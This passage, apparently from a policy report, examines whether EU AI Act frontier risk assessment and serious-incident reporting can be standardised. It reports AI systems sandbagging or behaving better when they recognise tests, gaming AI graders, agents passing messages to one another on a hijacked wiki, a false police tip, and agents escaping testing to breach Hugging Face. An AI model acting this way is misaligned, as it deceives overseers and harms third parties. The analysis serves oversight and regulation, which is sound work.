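OpenAI has three tiers for cyber offence. A Tier 1 model gives roughly the help that public sources give, or technical assistance with known attack methods. A Tier 2 model removes bottlenecks for small groups, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A Tier 3 model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

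OpenAI calls these thresholds measurable, but the document does not specify how many systems are "many" or how well defended a "hardened" one must be. The final decision also rests on a holistic judgement of all the evidence. Two laboratories could agree on whether a model had crossed Larch's 70 per cent line, but that line has no obvious connection to real attacks and reflects the danger less closely than OpenAI's description does.

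It also states its safety margin in words. It treats its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, and has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. This could be stricter or laxer than Larch's 10-point margin, depending on how often it cannot rule out a crossing.

Google took a different approach to Measure 4.1. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model needs the strictest treatment. In April 2026 the company added lower Tracked Capability Levels for certain risks, in an update to its post announcing an earlier version (Google DeepMind, 2025). These lower levels trigger a proportionate assessment and safeguards when a risk is significant but not yet critical, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Either approach can meet the Code's requirement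 for a tier that the model has not reached.

The two companies differ most on manipulation. Google defines capability levels for it, as it does for cyber and CBRN risks. OpenAI gives no tiers for it in its public document and calls its approach exploratory. It estimates the probability and severity of harm only for the other three risks, and argues that monitoring after release works better for manipulation than testing beforehand.

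OpenAI may well be right about influence campaigns, which depend on thousands of accounts and real audiences that pre-release tests cannot reproduce. But Measure 4.1 requires tiers for all four specified risks, and Measure 3.4 requires an estimate for each. The unredacted version that goes to the AI Office may contain more. If it does not, OpenAI has not fulfilled part of the Code. The field has little to offer on manipulation, and Anthropic did not list it when describing the framework it wrote for the Californian law, though it did list cyber, CBRN, sabotage and loss of control.

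OpenAI's wording is looser than the Code's in other places too. The Code requires external evaluators unless an exception applies, but OpenAI says it "may" seek input from outside experts, including independent evaluators. The Code waives the six-monthly report if a model's capabilities, tendencies and available tools have not changed, while OpenAI waives it if capabilities have not "materially" changed.

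It also includes figures in its definition of systemic risk, where the Code has none. The definition includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. An attack on an electricity company that cost €500 million and killed nobody would fall below both figures, but OpenAI might still count it as severe harm because the definition is not limited to these examples.

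This kind of variation predates the Code's full enforcement. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), a comparison of company frameworks, found that one framework used mostly qualitative indicators that did not clearly map to specific tests or numerical thresholds. It described another company's threshold for manipulation as exploratory.

### Which measures could become clauses in a standard?

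Many measures combine a definite instruction with an open-ended one, so the table sorts their parts separately. A standards committee could use the parts in the middle column after little more than editing.

| Commitment | Specific enough for a standard | Left to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Framework | Required contents; approval deadlines; yearly assessment; copy to the AI Office within five business days | When to run quick tests; what counts as state of the art |
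| 2. Identification | The four specified risks; the steps for finding others | Which other risks are systemic; how many scenarios to write, and about whom |
| 3. Analysis | External evaluators by default; 20 business days as a guide for testing; 30-day limit on delaying publication | Choice of tests; effort put into elicitation; form of the risk estimate |
| 4. Acceptance | Measurable tiers based on capabilities, one of them not yet reached; no release while the risk is unacceptable | Where the tiers lie; size of the safety margin; what is acceptable |
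| 5. Safeguards | Nothing beyond the duty to have them | Which safeguards to use; how to test them; how often they may fail |
| 7. Model Report | Contents; five random samples per evaluation; filing deadlines; six-monthly updates | Conditions that would undermine the case for release |
| 8. Responsibility | Four responsibilities and who should hold them | How many resources are appropriate; how to judge the risk culture |
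| 10. Documentation | Records to keep, for at least ten years | Whether a public summary is necessary |

All nine choices Larch's developer made belong in the last column. A standard based on the middle column would be a process standard, which an auditor could use to check that the developer had tiers, hired outside testers, added a margin and filed on time. But the auditor would also have to pass another developer that did all this with a margin of only 1 point.

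*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) provides in its recitals that signatories may be able to rely on international standards where these cover the chapter's provisions. A standard could start by requiring companies to specify a test, the test conditions and a score for every tier, without setting the scores itself at first. OpenAI would then have to replace "many" with a number, and the AI Office could see whether one company's Tier 3 begins where another's Tier 2 does.

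## Is frontier risk assessment mature enough to standardise?

Replacing "many" with a number helps only if somebody can measure it. EU rules for tests that diagnose diseases such as HIV are a good example of measurement that works. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, reports that these rules specify the number of experiments, who administers the test, which figures to record and what scores the test must reach.

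Rules that set a pass mark for diagnostic tests need four things. Everyone must use the same definition of terms such as "positive result". Repeating the experiment must give about the same figure. The test must be valid, meaning that good results in the laboratory predict good results in patients. The pass mark must also have a reason behind it, such as the number of infections that a weaker test would miss.

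In 2024, Pouget and Zuhdi cited a review by the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, which rated eight promising AI standards middling or poor for maturity and detail. No existing AI standard at the time dealt directly with general-purpose models. Later that year, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), at the think tanks RAND and Interface, noted that there were no standards for the quality of the evaluations that the AI Act requires. Researchers have since learned a good deal about testing frontier models, much of it about how easily the tests go wrong.

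### Agreeing on words

The general vocabulary is fairly well developed. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, define terms such as robustness and controllability. They also publish ISO/IEC 42001 on how organisations manage AI and ISO/IEC 23894 on AI risk management. The US standards agency NIST has a similar AI Risk Management Framework.

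These documents give a company a structure for its work but few measurements. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) note in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* that such documents typically don't prescribe a common set of metrics. Pouget and Zuhdi similarly criticised ISO/IEC 23894 and the NIST framework for leaving companies to decide which risks are acceptable without meaningful guidance on how.

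Some of the terms that matter most for Article 55 have competing meanings. According to Pouget and Zuhdi, the Commission has clarified that "state of the art" refers to well-established techniques and excludes experimental methods that lack technological maturity. In the Code, the term refers to the forefront of the field. A published standard could describe only established techniques, so companies that followed it might fall short of the Code.

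Risk assessments need to define even what counts as "success". *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) describes how OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, which it trained to refuse dangerous requests. When the model refused a task in a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This is the cautious choice, but another company could count refusals as failures.

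Suppose a model solves 20 of the 50 hacking exercises that Larch's developer uses, fails 14 and refuses 16. Its score is 40 per cent if refusals count as failures and 72 per cent if they count as successes. On the developer's scale, the first score puts the model in Tier 2 and the second in Tier 3, where the developer is not allowed to release it. A committee could settle how to count refusals with one sentence in a standard.

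### One model, many scores

Scores also depend on the test setup. The clearest public evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method) of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player must work out. It doesn't test for danger, but its organiser, ARC Prize, publishes results for different setups side by side.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on one setup and 70.3 per cent on another in November 2026, according to an ARC Prize announcement quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The setups differed in their harness, the software that connects a model to a test. The standard harness is the same for every company and carries forward only the notes the model selects. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long conversations.

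*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, gives a fuller breakdown of results for the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, by how much reasoning the testers allowed.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

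If these were scores on Larch's hacking exercises, the same model could fall into any of the three tiers: Tier 1 at low effort on the standard harness, Tier 2 at maximum effort on that harness, and Tier 3 on the adapted harness. Evaluators also can't assume that more reasoning always helps, since on the standard harness the model scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little.

OpenAI had complained about the standard harness before. In *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, it explained that the harness discarded the reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and cut off the older parts of long conversations. OpenAI's own products keep the reasoning and summarise the older parts. The complaint was fair, but OpenAI also had an interest in a high score. In a test for dangerous abilities, a company has an interest in a low score, and it could report the lower figure from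 the standard harness and defend that harness as neutral.

ARC Prize now reports both results with clear labels, because the standard harness compares models on equal terms while the adapted one measures what a model can do with its maker's tools. The adapted result matters more for risk assessment, since a criminal who buys access to the product also gets the tools. A standard could likewise require a score from each setup.

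### Best results and worst results

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when testers repeat easy questions. The researchers, who work at Google, tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find simple, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote the prompts in families of four close variants.

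The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of prompts correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Across all 18 models, the gap between what a model got right at least once and what it got right every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

Some of this is arithmetic, because a model with a 97 per cent chance of being right on each try has only an 89 per cent chance of being right four times in a row. Kelly and colleagues also kept only starting prompts that at least one of five models had failed during development, so their figures overstate how often models fail at ordinary simple tasks.

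The distinction between the best and the worst result is still useful for a standard. The best result matters for a dangerous ability and the worst for a safeguard, because an attacker can keep trying until something works. Larch's safeguards stop 97 per cent of attempts at misuse, but if each attempt has an independent 3 per cent chance of success, somebody who makes 100 attempts has a 95 per cent chance of getting through at least once. "Success rate" is therefore too vague a term for a standard, which would have to specify how many attempts a capability test allows and how many a safeguard must withstand.

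### How much can a clean result prove?

Companies would like to report that a model never succeeded at something dangerous. How much this proves depends on how often they tried.

Suppose testers ask a model to carry out an attack *n* times and it fails every time. If its true chance of success on each attempt is *p*, the probability of seeing no successes is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

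(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If a company reports no successes in ten attempts, it cannot rule out, at the usual level of confidence, that the attack works as often as about 26 per cent of the time.

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If an attack fails in all of more than about 30 attempts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts. To show at that confidence level that an attack works less than once in 10,000 tries, a company therefore needs about 30,000 failures in a row. At a hypothetical $100 per attempt, testing one type of attack would cost $3 million.

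The formula also requires attempts to be independent and to resemble what real attackers would do. Asking the same question a thousand times in the same words doesn't meet this requirement, because it gives a very precise estimate only of how the model answers that question.

The same kind of calculation exposes a weakness in Larch's assessment. The outside team got the model to solve 58 per cent of fifty exercises. If those fifty are a random sample of the exercises that the team could have set, the usual 95 per cent interval is

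58% ± 1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42 / 50),

or roughly 44 to 72 per cent. The top of that range is above the 70 per cent line for Tier 3. The developer's margin of 10 points therefore doesn't quite cover the luck of the draw, let alone weak testing or safeguards that fail. With 500 exercises the interval would narrow to between 54 and 62 per cent.

None of this mathematics is new or specific to AI. Raza and colleagues already require a confidence interval for every score in their framework, and a standard could require the same without further scientific advances.

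### What do the public benchmarks cover?

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined whether companies' commonly reported benchmarks test for the dangers listed in the Code. It selected five benchmarks from public documents by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam, for a total of 194,955 questions.

Experts first labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand, using a list of 13 capabilities and 9 behavioural tendencies, one fewer of each than in the final Code. The team then tested three AI models as judges and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed best with the experts. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies. The model then labelled the full collection and could give a question several labels.

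| What the questions test | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state false information as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| CBRN capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

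The choice of benchmarks explains a good part of the zeros, which attracted the most attention. Prandi and colleagues left the SecureBio test out of their six benchmarks, although their own survey lists it and OpenAI and Anthropic both use it. Specialised tests also existed for some of the missing abilities. In April 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which tests whether models can copy themselves.

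The count for hallucination is inflated because more than half of the questions in the study are ones that developers don't use to report results. The biggest benchmark in the collection, MMLU, accounts for 115,700 questions, which is the size of its whole public dataset. That includes 99,842 extra questions meant for training, whereas the test on which companies report scores has 14,042. The extra questions don't affect the zeros.

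The study also puts coverage of harmful manipulation at 88.2 per cent, against 0.8 per cent for cyber offence, 1.7 per cent for CBRN risks and 0.4 per cent for loss of control. The manipulation figure is so high because the study counts every question on hallucination and bias as relevant. But a wrong answer in a history quiz is not an attempt to deceive, and only the 642 questions on manipulation itself, about 0.3 per cent of the total, clearly belong in the category.

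Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies commission more specialised tests, often in confidence, from organisations such as METR. Their complaint is about the evidence outsiders can see, and it is convincing. In 2025 a company could not have used its published scores on these benchmarks to show that it had assessed the Code's four specified risks.

Some of the gaps have since narrowed. TasteVal tests how well models design AI research experiments, which bears on one of the three capabilities that had no questions. Raza and colleagues propose scoring an AI agent on its whole sequence of actions, including how often it acts unsafely and whether it asks for confirmation first. Mowshowitz quotes results from another new test, GDPx, on which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6 per cent for alignment, four times the previous best. Much of the gain came from asking permission before acting and not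 leaking personal data.

The new tests still need scrutiny before anyone writes them into a standard. Mowshowitz reports criticism that TasteVal has serious problems, and suspects that Astra's score on it may involve leakage, where test material reaches the model beforehand. Researchers are still working out how to design sound safety benchmarks, in papers such as *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026).

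### Does the test predict the harm?

Validity is the weakest of the four conditions. According to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, the second International AI Safety Report (2026) describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmarks are too limited to reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. The Joint Research Centre's *AI benchmarking* (2025) describes a review of about 110 studies that looked for shortcomings in benchmarks, amid concern about their use for high-impact capabilities and systemic risks.

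One cause is that models may have seen the questions during training. Prandi and colleagues note that OpenAI trained GPT-4 partly on data from two mathematics benchmarks. Raza and colleagues would discard a benchmark once this contamination reaches 40 per cent. Safety scores can also rise simply because a model has become more capable, and a company might then present gains in capability as progress on safety, a problem known as "safetywashing".

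Another problem is that a capable model can recognise when it is being tested, because test tasks are often tidier than real ones, with invented company names and a convenient goal. It may then behave better than it would with real users. It may also sandbag (deliberately underperform), for instance because a high score on a dangerous task would lead its developer to restrict it.

Test recognition also undermines estimates of failure rates. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of real conversations but never when it suspects a test. Testers could run 30,000 obvious tests without a failure and conclude that the rate is below 0.01 per cent. The calculation would be correct, but it would apply only to obvious tests.

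Evaluators can make tests more realistic, train a model briefly on a task to see whether hidden ability emerges, or read its reasoning for signs that it has noticed the test. The last method is becoming less dependable. Martino Lena recounts that OpenAI reported that monitoring GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder and less reliable, but released the model anyway and treated its underlying alignment as the main safeguard. Mowshowitz adds that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing output that AI graders will rate highly, which is a problem because AI models now grade many tests.

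The problem is worse for some risks than for others. A model that breaks into a realistic copy of a company's network has shown that it can break into networks of that kind. Tests for biological weapons have to stop well short of making one. A tester can check whether a model explains a laboratory method correctly, but not whether a novice would succeed in using the explanation to make a weapon. Tests for loss of control are supposed to establish, among other things, whether the model is honest during the test itself.

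Success is also stronger evidence than failure, because a model that fails to break into the network may have been sandbagging. A standard could therefore treat success as proof of an ability and require extra evidence from a company that claims its model lacks it.

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposed a "dual trigger" based on both a model's capabilities and its results on safety benchmarks. It also found that safety benchmarks were still in development, so half of the proposed trigger is not yet ready. The paper was one of six outside studies that the Joint Research Centre published in October 2025 to help put the Act's rules on general-purpose models into practice, and it does not necessarily reflect the Commission's view.

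### Where do the thresholds come from?

None of the risk tiers that companies have published appears to be based on measured harm. OpenAI and Google use threat scenarios and expert judgement to describe levels of model ability that would worry them. The tiers may well be sensible, but nobody has shown that harm increases sharply at the boundaries between them.

The worst AI scenarios haven't happened, so risk assessors can't look up past cases the way an engineer can look up thousands of failures to learn how often a type of brake fails. Cyber offence is probably the first risk for which this could change, because attacks are frequent and victims often investigate them. With enough cases, researchers could check whether models with higher test scores do more damage.

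A precise threshold can make it easy to overlook a lack of evidence. Raza and colleagues give a system the lowest safety rating if at least 20 per cent of its actions are unsafe. An auditor can easily check this, which makes it much better than a vague term like "appropriate". But it is unclear why the threshold should be 20 per cent rather than 5, and the framework's developers say it still needs validation in real use.

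Even with better data, somebody would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. Pouget and Zuhdi reported that standards experts at CEN and CENELEC were reluctant to set such limits for fundamental rights, because they felt they had neither the expertise nor the authority. Consumer and digital rights groups agreed that such decisions belong in the democratic process. The same objection applies at least as strongly to deciding how many deaths from a cyberattack are acceptable. Companies currently make these decisions for themselves, which is harder to defend than leaving them to a standards committee.

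### How functional safety standardised what it could not measure

Other industries have written standards under similar uncertainty. Functional safety is the branch of engineering that keeps control systems from causing accidents when something fails, for instance by shutting down a chemical plant before a tank bursts. Its main international standard, IEC 61508, first appeared in the late 1990s, when software was already taking over such jobs but nobody could measure its reliability well enough.

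The standard has four safety integrity levels, and the more dangerous a failure would be, the higher the level a system must reach. For a system in continuous use, the lowest level requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and the highest fewer than one in 100 million hours.

Testing alone could not prove that a system had reached the highest level, because the formula for clean results would require about 300 million hours without a failure, or some 34,000 years. For physical parts, the standard uses failure rates, which engineers can calculate from data on components. Software doesn't wear out but fails because somebody made a mistake in writing it, so the standard lists design and testing methods for software and recommends them more strongly at higher levels. The car and medical device industries later adapted this approach.

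This is an encouraging precedent for AI, although testing cannot confirm that software developed with these methods fails as rarely as its level suggests. Following the methods still gives reasonable grounds for confidence in the software, and engineers accept the limitation partly because they can take ordinary software apart and check each component against its specification.

They can't do the same with a large AI model. Pouget and Zuhdi compare machine learning systems to the human body rather than an engine, because people have to judge these systems mostly by testing what they do. The 2010 edition of the software part of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI in safety-critical systems. By 2024 ISO and IEC had announced work on ISO/IEC TS 22440, which covers AI in safety functions, but as a technical specification, the form they use when a subject is still too uncertain for a full standard.

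A process standard for frontier models would give weaker assurance than IEC 61508 gives for ordinary software. It would need to rely more on outside testers and on monitoring after release, because nobody can inspect a model's design the way they can inspect the design of ordinary software.

### Now, later or in stages?

Pouget and Zuhdi argue that precise standards are needed soon, because vague ones make compliance expensive and enforcement inconsistent. They want standards bodies to spell out how safety requirements apply to general-purpose models, and suggest technical reports as a faster option than full standards. Paskov and colleagues propose a dedicated EU taskforce on evaluation standards. Prandi and colleagues would like a new benchmark built around the Code's lists, or a set of specialised ones. They tell companies not to wait for perfect tests, but also warn regulators against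 relying too much on benchmarks of any kind.

Existing international standards mostly put process first, and Raza and colleagues take a similar approach to evaluation. Their eight dimensions, such as safety, fairness and human oversight, specify what evaluators must examine, while the measurements vary with the type of system. This lets a committee start early and add measurements as they mature. But the committee may never add them, because companies that can already show a certificate have little reason to ask for a stricter test.

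Martino Lena is more sceptical. She thinks it is overly optimistic to ask regulators for fixed safety standards when the technology moves so fast, and suspects that such standards are the wrong target. She would prefer the next version of the Code to require companies to disclose their judgement calls, such as how they count refusals, in a public list of decision points maintained by the AI Office. The AI Office would specify where a company must justify its choices, but not what counts as a good justification. According to Pouget and Zuhdi, some standards organisations went further and suggested that the EU should not use its product safety framework at all for requirements that involve "subjective testing" and demand a high level of legal certainty.

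The sceptics are right that a weak test could do lasting damage once it is in a standard, and the presumption of conformity makes this worse. Suppose the Commission had cited a standard that required only a plain harness, and a company used such a harness to test a model like GPT-6 Astra. The company would report a score of 63 per cent, although the model could reach almost 100 with its maker's own tools, and the AI Office would have to presume that the evaluation was good enough.

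Benchmarks named in a standard also go out of date quickly. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, leading models scored under 1 per cent. By early September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9 per cent on the adapted harness. A committee that had chosen the benchmark at its launch would still have been in the early stages of drafting the standard by then.

These are arguments against fixing particular tests and pass marks, but a standard could contain much else. Martino Lena's list of decision points would make a good process standard, because every company would have to explain the same choices in the same order. Waiting also leaves each company to choose its own harness, number of attempts and treatment of refusals, which means the AI Office cannot compare the results.

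### A verdict for each kind of standard

A process standard is feasible now, though it would not guarantee good tests. It could require a company to name a test for every risk tier, use outside evaluators, record and explain its choices, and keep checking the model after release. Companies already do much of this under the Code, and functional safety shows that industries can work with such rules for decades before they can measure everything.

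Whether measurement is ready to standardise depends on how much the standards try to specify. Rules on how to run and report any test are ready. They could require results from both a common harness and the company's best one, a stated number of attempts, a fixed treatment of refusals, and a confidence interval. They could also require a safety margin at least as large as the sampling error, which would have caught the problem with Larch.

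Among complete test protocols, those for cyber offence are the best candidates for standardisation, because testers can build realistic targets and see whether a model can break into them. Protocols for CBRN risks could standardise tests of knowledge and laboratory planning, with the questions kept secret, but they would be weaker evidence of whether a real attack would succeed. Protocols for manipulation and loss of control are not ready to standardise. For all four risks, the standard should describe what makes a test acceptable, and the current tests should be listed in a separate document that can be updated every few months.

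Performance standards for dangerous abilities would be premature. A standards committee could not explain why a maximum test score of 20 per cent, for example, is safe, and it has no mandate to decide how much risk Europeans should accept. If the EU wants such limits before the evidence improves, the Commission should set them, state openly that they are provisional political decisions, and give a date for reviewing them.

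## Can the reporting of serious incidents be standardised?

Setting sensible limits on dangerous abilities requires evidence of the harm that models actually cause, and much of that evidence would have to come from incident reports. Reporting also looks easier to standardise than risk assessment, since most of a report is a record of what happened.

Article 55(1)(c) requires reports of serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay", including, "as appropriate", to national authorities. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

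### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

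The definition suits providers of AI systems better than providers of models. Suppose a hospital uses triage software that another company built on Larch, the invented model from earlier, and the software sends home a patient who then dies. The software has malfunctioned, so its maker has an incident to report. Whether Larch's developer has one too depends on how broadly "indirectly" is interpreted. The Code's requirement is broad, because signatories must report whenever their model's involvement led to the harm, directly or indirectly.

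The threshold is high in other respects. Harm must actually occur, so a near miss does not count. On a literal reading, if a model shut down a power grid for a day and engineers then fully restored the supply, the incident would not meet the infrastructure test, although any deaths would count.

The Code also sets a deadline for reporting a "serious cybersecurity breach", which includes cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights. Article 3(49) does not mention such breaches, although Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that the Commission's non-binding guidelines include them. The Code's glossary provides that the Act's definition prevails for any term that Article 3 defines, so a company could argue that it has to report a breach only if the breach also caused one of the four harms. The drafters are very unlikely to have intended this.

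### Noticing an incident and tracing it to a model

A provider can report only the incidents it knows of. Under Measure 9.1, signatories look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and tell users and downstream providers how to report problems. The Code's suggested monitoring methods include watching public forums (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*).

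This matters because outsiders are often the first to notice incidents. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that OpenAI's agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there, mostly to pass messages to one another, before outside researchers found them. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, according to Hoefer (2026), *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

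The Code's deadlines run from the day a signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. Under such a rule, the reporting period for the Philadelphia tip would have started more than two months after the event. This gives companies with poor monitoring more time after an incident to report it, which discourages good monitoring.

A signatory must report a serious incident even without proof of a causal link to its model, if it suspects one "with reasonable likelihood". The Code does not make clear whether the reporting deadline runs from that suspicion or only from when the signatory knows that its model was involved.

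Article 73, the equivalent rule for high-risk systems, seems stricter. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reads the deadlines as starting only once the provider also sees a likely link, which would bring the two regimes closer. A standard could settle when the deadlines start for GPAI models by defining awareness as the moment when a named employee has evidence that meets a stated test.

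### Commitment 9's deadlines and contents

Except for cybersecurity breaches, the Code's deadlines for a first report match those in Article 73.

| Harm | Commitment 9 of the Code | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment; infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

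A company may miss the Code's deadlines only "in exceptional circumstances". Companies have twice as long to report a death as a cybersecurity breach, perhaps because a breach can spread while the company investigates, and the model's part in a death may take longer to establish.

The initial report has seven items: the incident's start and end dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the available material on the model's role, the company's response, and any action it recommends to the authorities. Two more items can follow. One is a root cause analysis, including the inputs and outputs that led to the incident and any safeguards that failed. The other covers related patterns from monitoring after release, such as data on near misses.

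The company must send an intermediate report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The glossary defines an incident as resolved once the company has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to deal with the related systemic risks. The company will usually be the first to judge whether it has done this, so it has considerable control over when its final report is due. It must keep its records for at least five years.

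On 4 November 2025, the Commission published a form for reporting serious incidents, with fields that follow Commitment 9 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*). *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, notes that the form lacks a field one would expect, showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

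More seriously, the Code's list includes the dates of the incident but not the date on which the company learned of its model's involvement. Every deadline depends on that date, so an official could not tell from the nine items whether a report was on time. Commitment 9 also does not require the company to tell the victim. According to Fischer and Presta, when an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, the company waited a month before informing the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox.

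A separate form for high-risk systems accompanied the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which describes incident reporting as an early warning system and a way to hold providers to account. The draft does not cover general-purpose models, but its explanations of the four harms are still useful because Articles 55 and 73 use the same definition of a serious incident.

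### One event, several clocks

Other EU laws have their own reporting duties. NIS2, the cybersecurity directive, covers organisations in sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing. The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, and its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026.

| Law | Who reports | To whom | First deadlines | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
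| AI Act, Article 55 and the Code | Provider of a model with systemic risk | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2 to 15 days | Learning of the model's involvement |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | National market surveillance authority | 2 to 15 days | Learning of the incident |
| NIS2 | Organisation providing the affected service | National cybersecurity authority or response team | 24 hours, then 72 hours | Learning of a significant incident |
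| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer of the product | National response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours, then 72 hours | Learning of an exploited flaw or severe incident |
| GDPR | Organisation responsible for the personal data | Data protection authority | 72 hours | Learning of a data breach |

Suppose Larch escapes from a test, breaks into a European cloud company's systems through a flaw in another company's software, and copies the customer records. The cloud company notices at 9 a.m. on Monday. Under NIS2 it must send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and a fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday, when its GDPR notification is also due. On Monday afternoon it tells the software maker, which then has 24 hours to send its own early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. Larch's developer recognises its model in the logs only on Friday, so its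 report to the AI Office is due the following Wednesday.

The three companies would send six reports in ten days. Most would describe the attacker as unknown. Unless the authorities shared a reference number, somebody would have to match the reports by hand.

The software maker might even argue that it had nothing to report, because under the Cyber Resilience Act a flaw counts as actively exploited when a "malicious actor" has used it. After the July intrusion into Hugging Face, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It is an open question whether a model can be a malicious actor when nobody told it to attack.

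The AI Act removes some of this duplication for high-risk systems. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains that providers with equivalent duties under a law such as NIS2 need to report only infringements of fundamental-rights obligations under Article 73. Article 55 has no such rule. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point for reports under several EU laws, including NIS2 and the GDPR. This would save companies from filing the same facts several times but would not by itself align the definitions.

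### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July 2026. The Record reported that the company had by then contained the attack and told law enforcement, but knew only that an autonomous AI agent was responsible. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) dates the attack to 11 to 13 July and says OpenAI did not detect it for days. An AI model wrote the OECD summary, but its dates, a Saturday to a Monday, fit the weekend of activity described in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

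OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were behind the breach. The company had been internally testing the cyber abilities of these models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, according to International Security Journal's *OpenAI and Hugging Face detail AI-driven security incident*.

The MEP Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* and GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* both report that OpenAI did notify the AI Office, but neither gives a date. Even if Benifei is right, OpenAI could have met the Code's deadline, because nothing in Commitment 9 prevents a company from telling the public before the regulator. The company knew of its models' involvement by 21 July at the latest, so its five-day deadline fell no later than 26 July.

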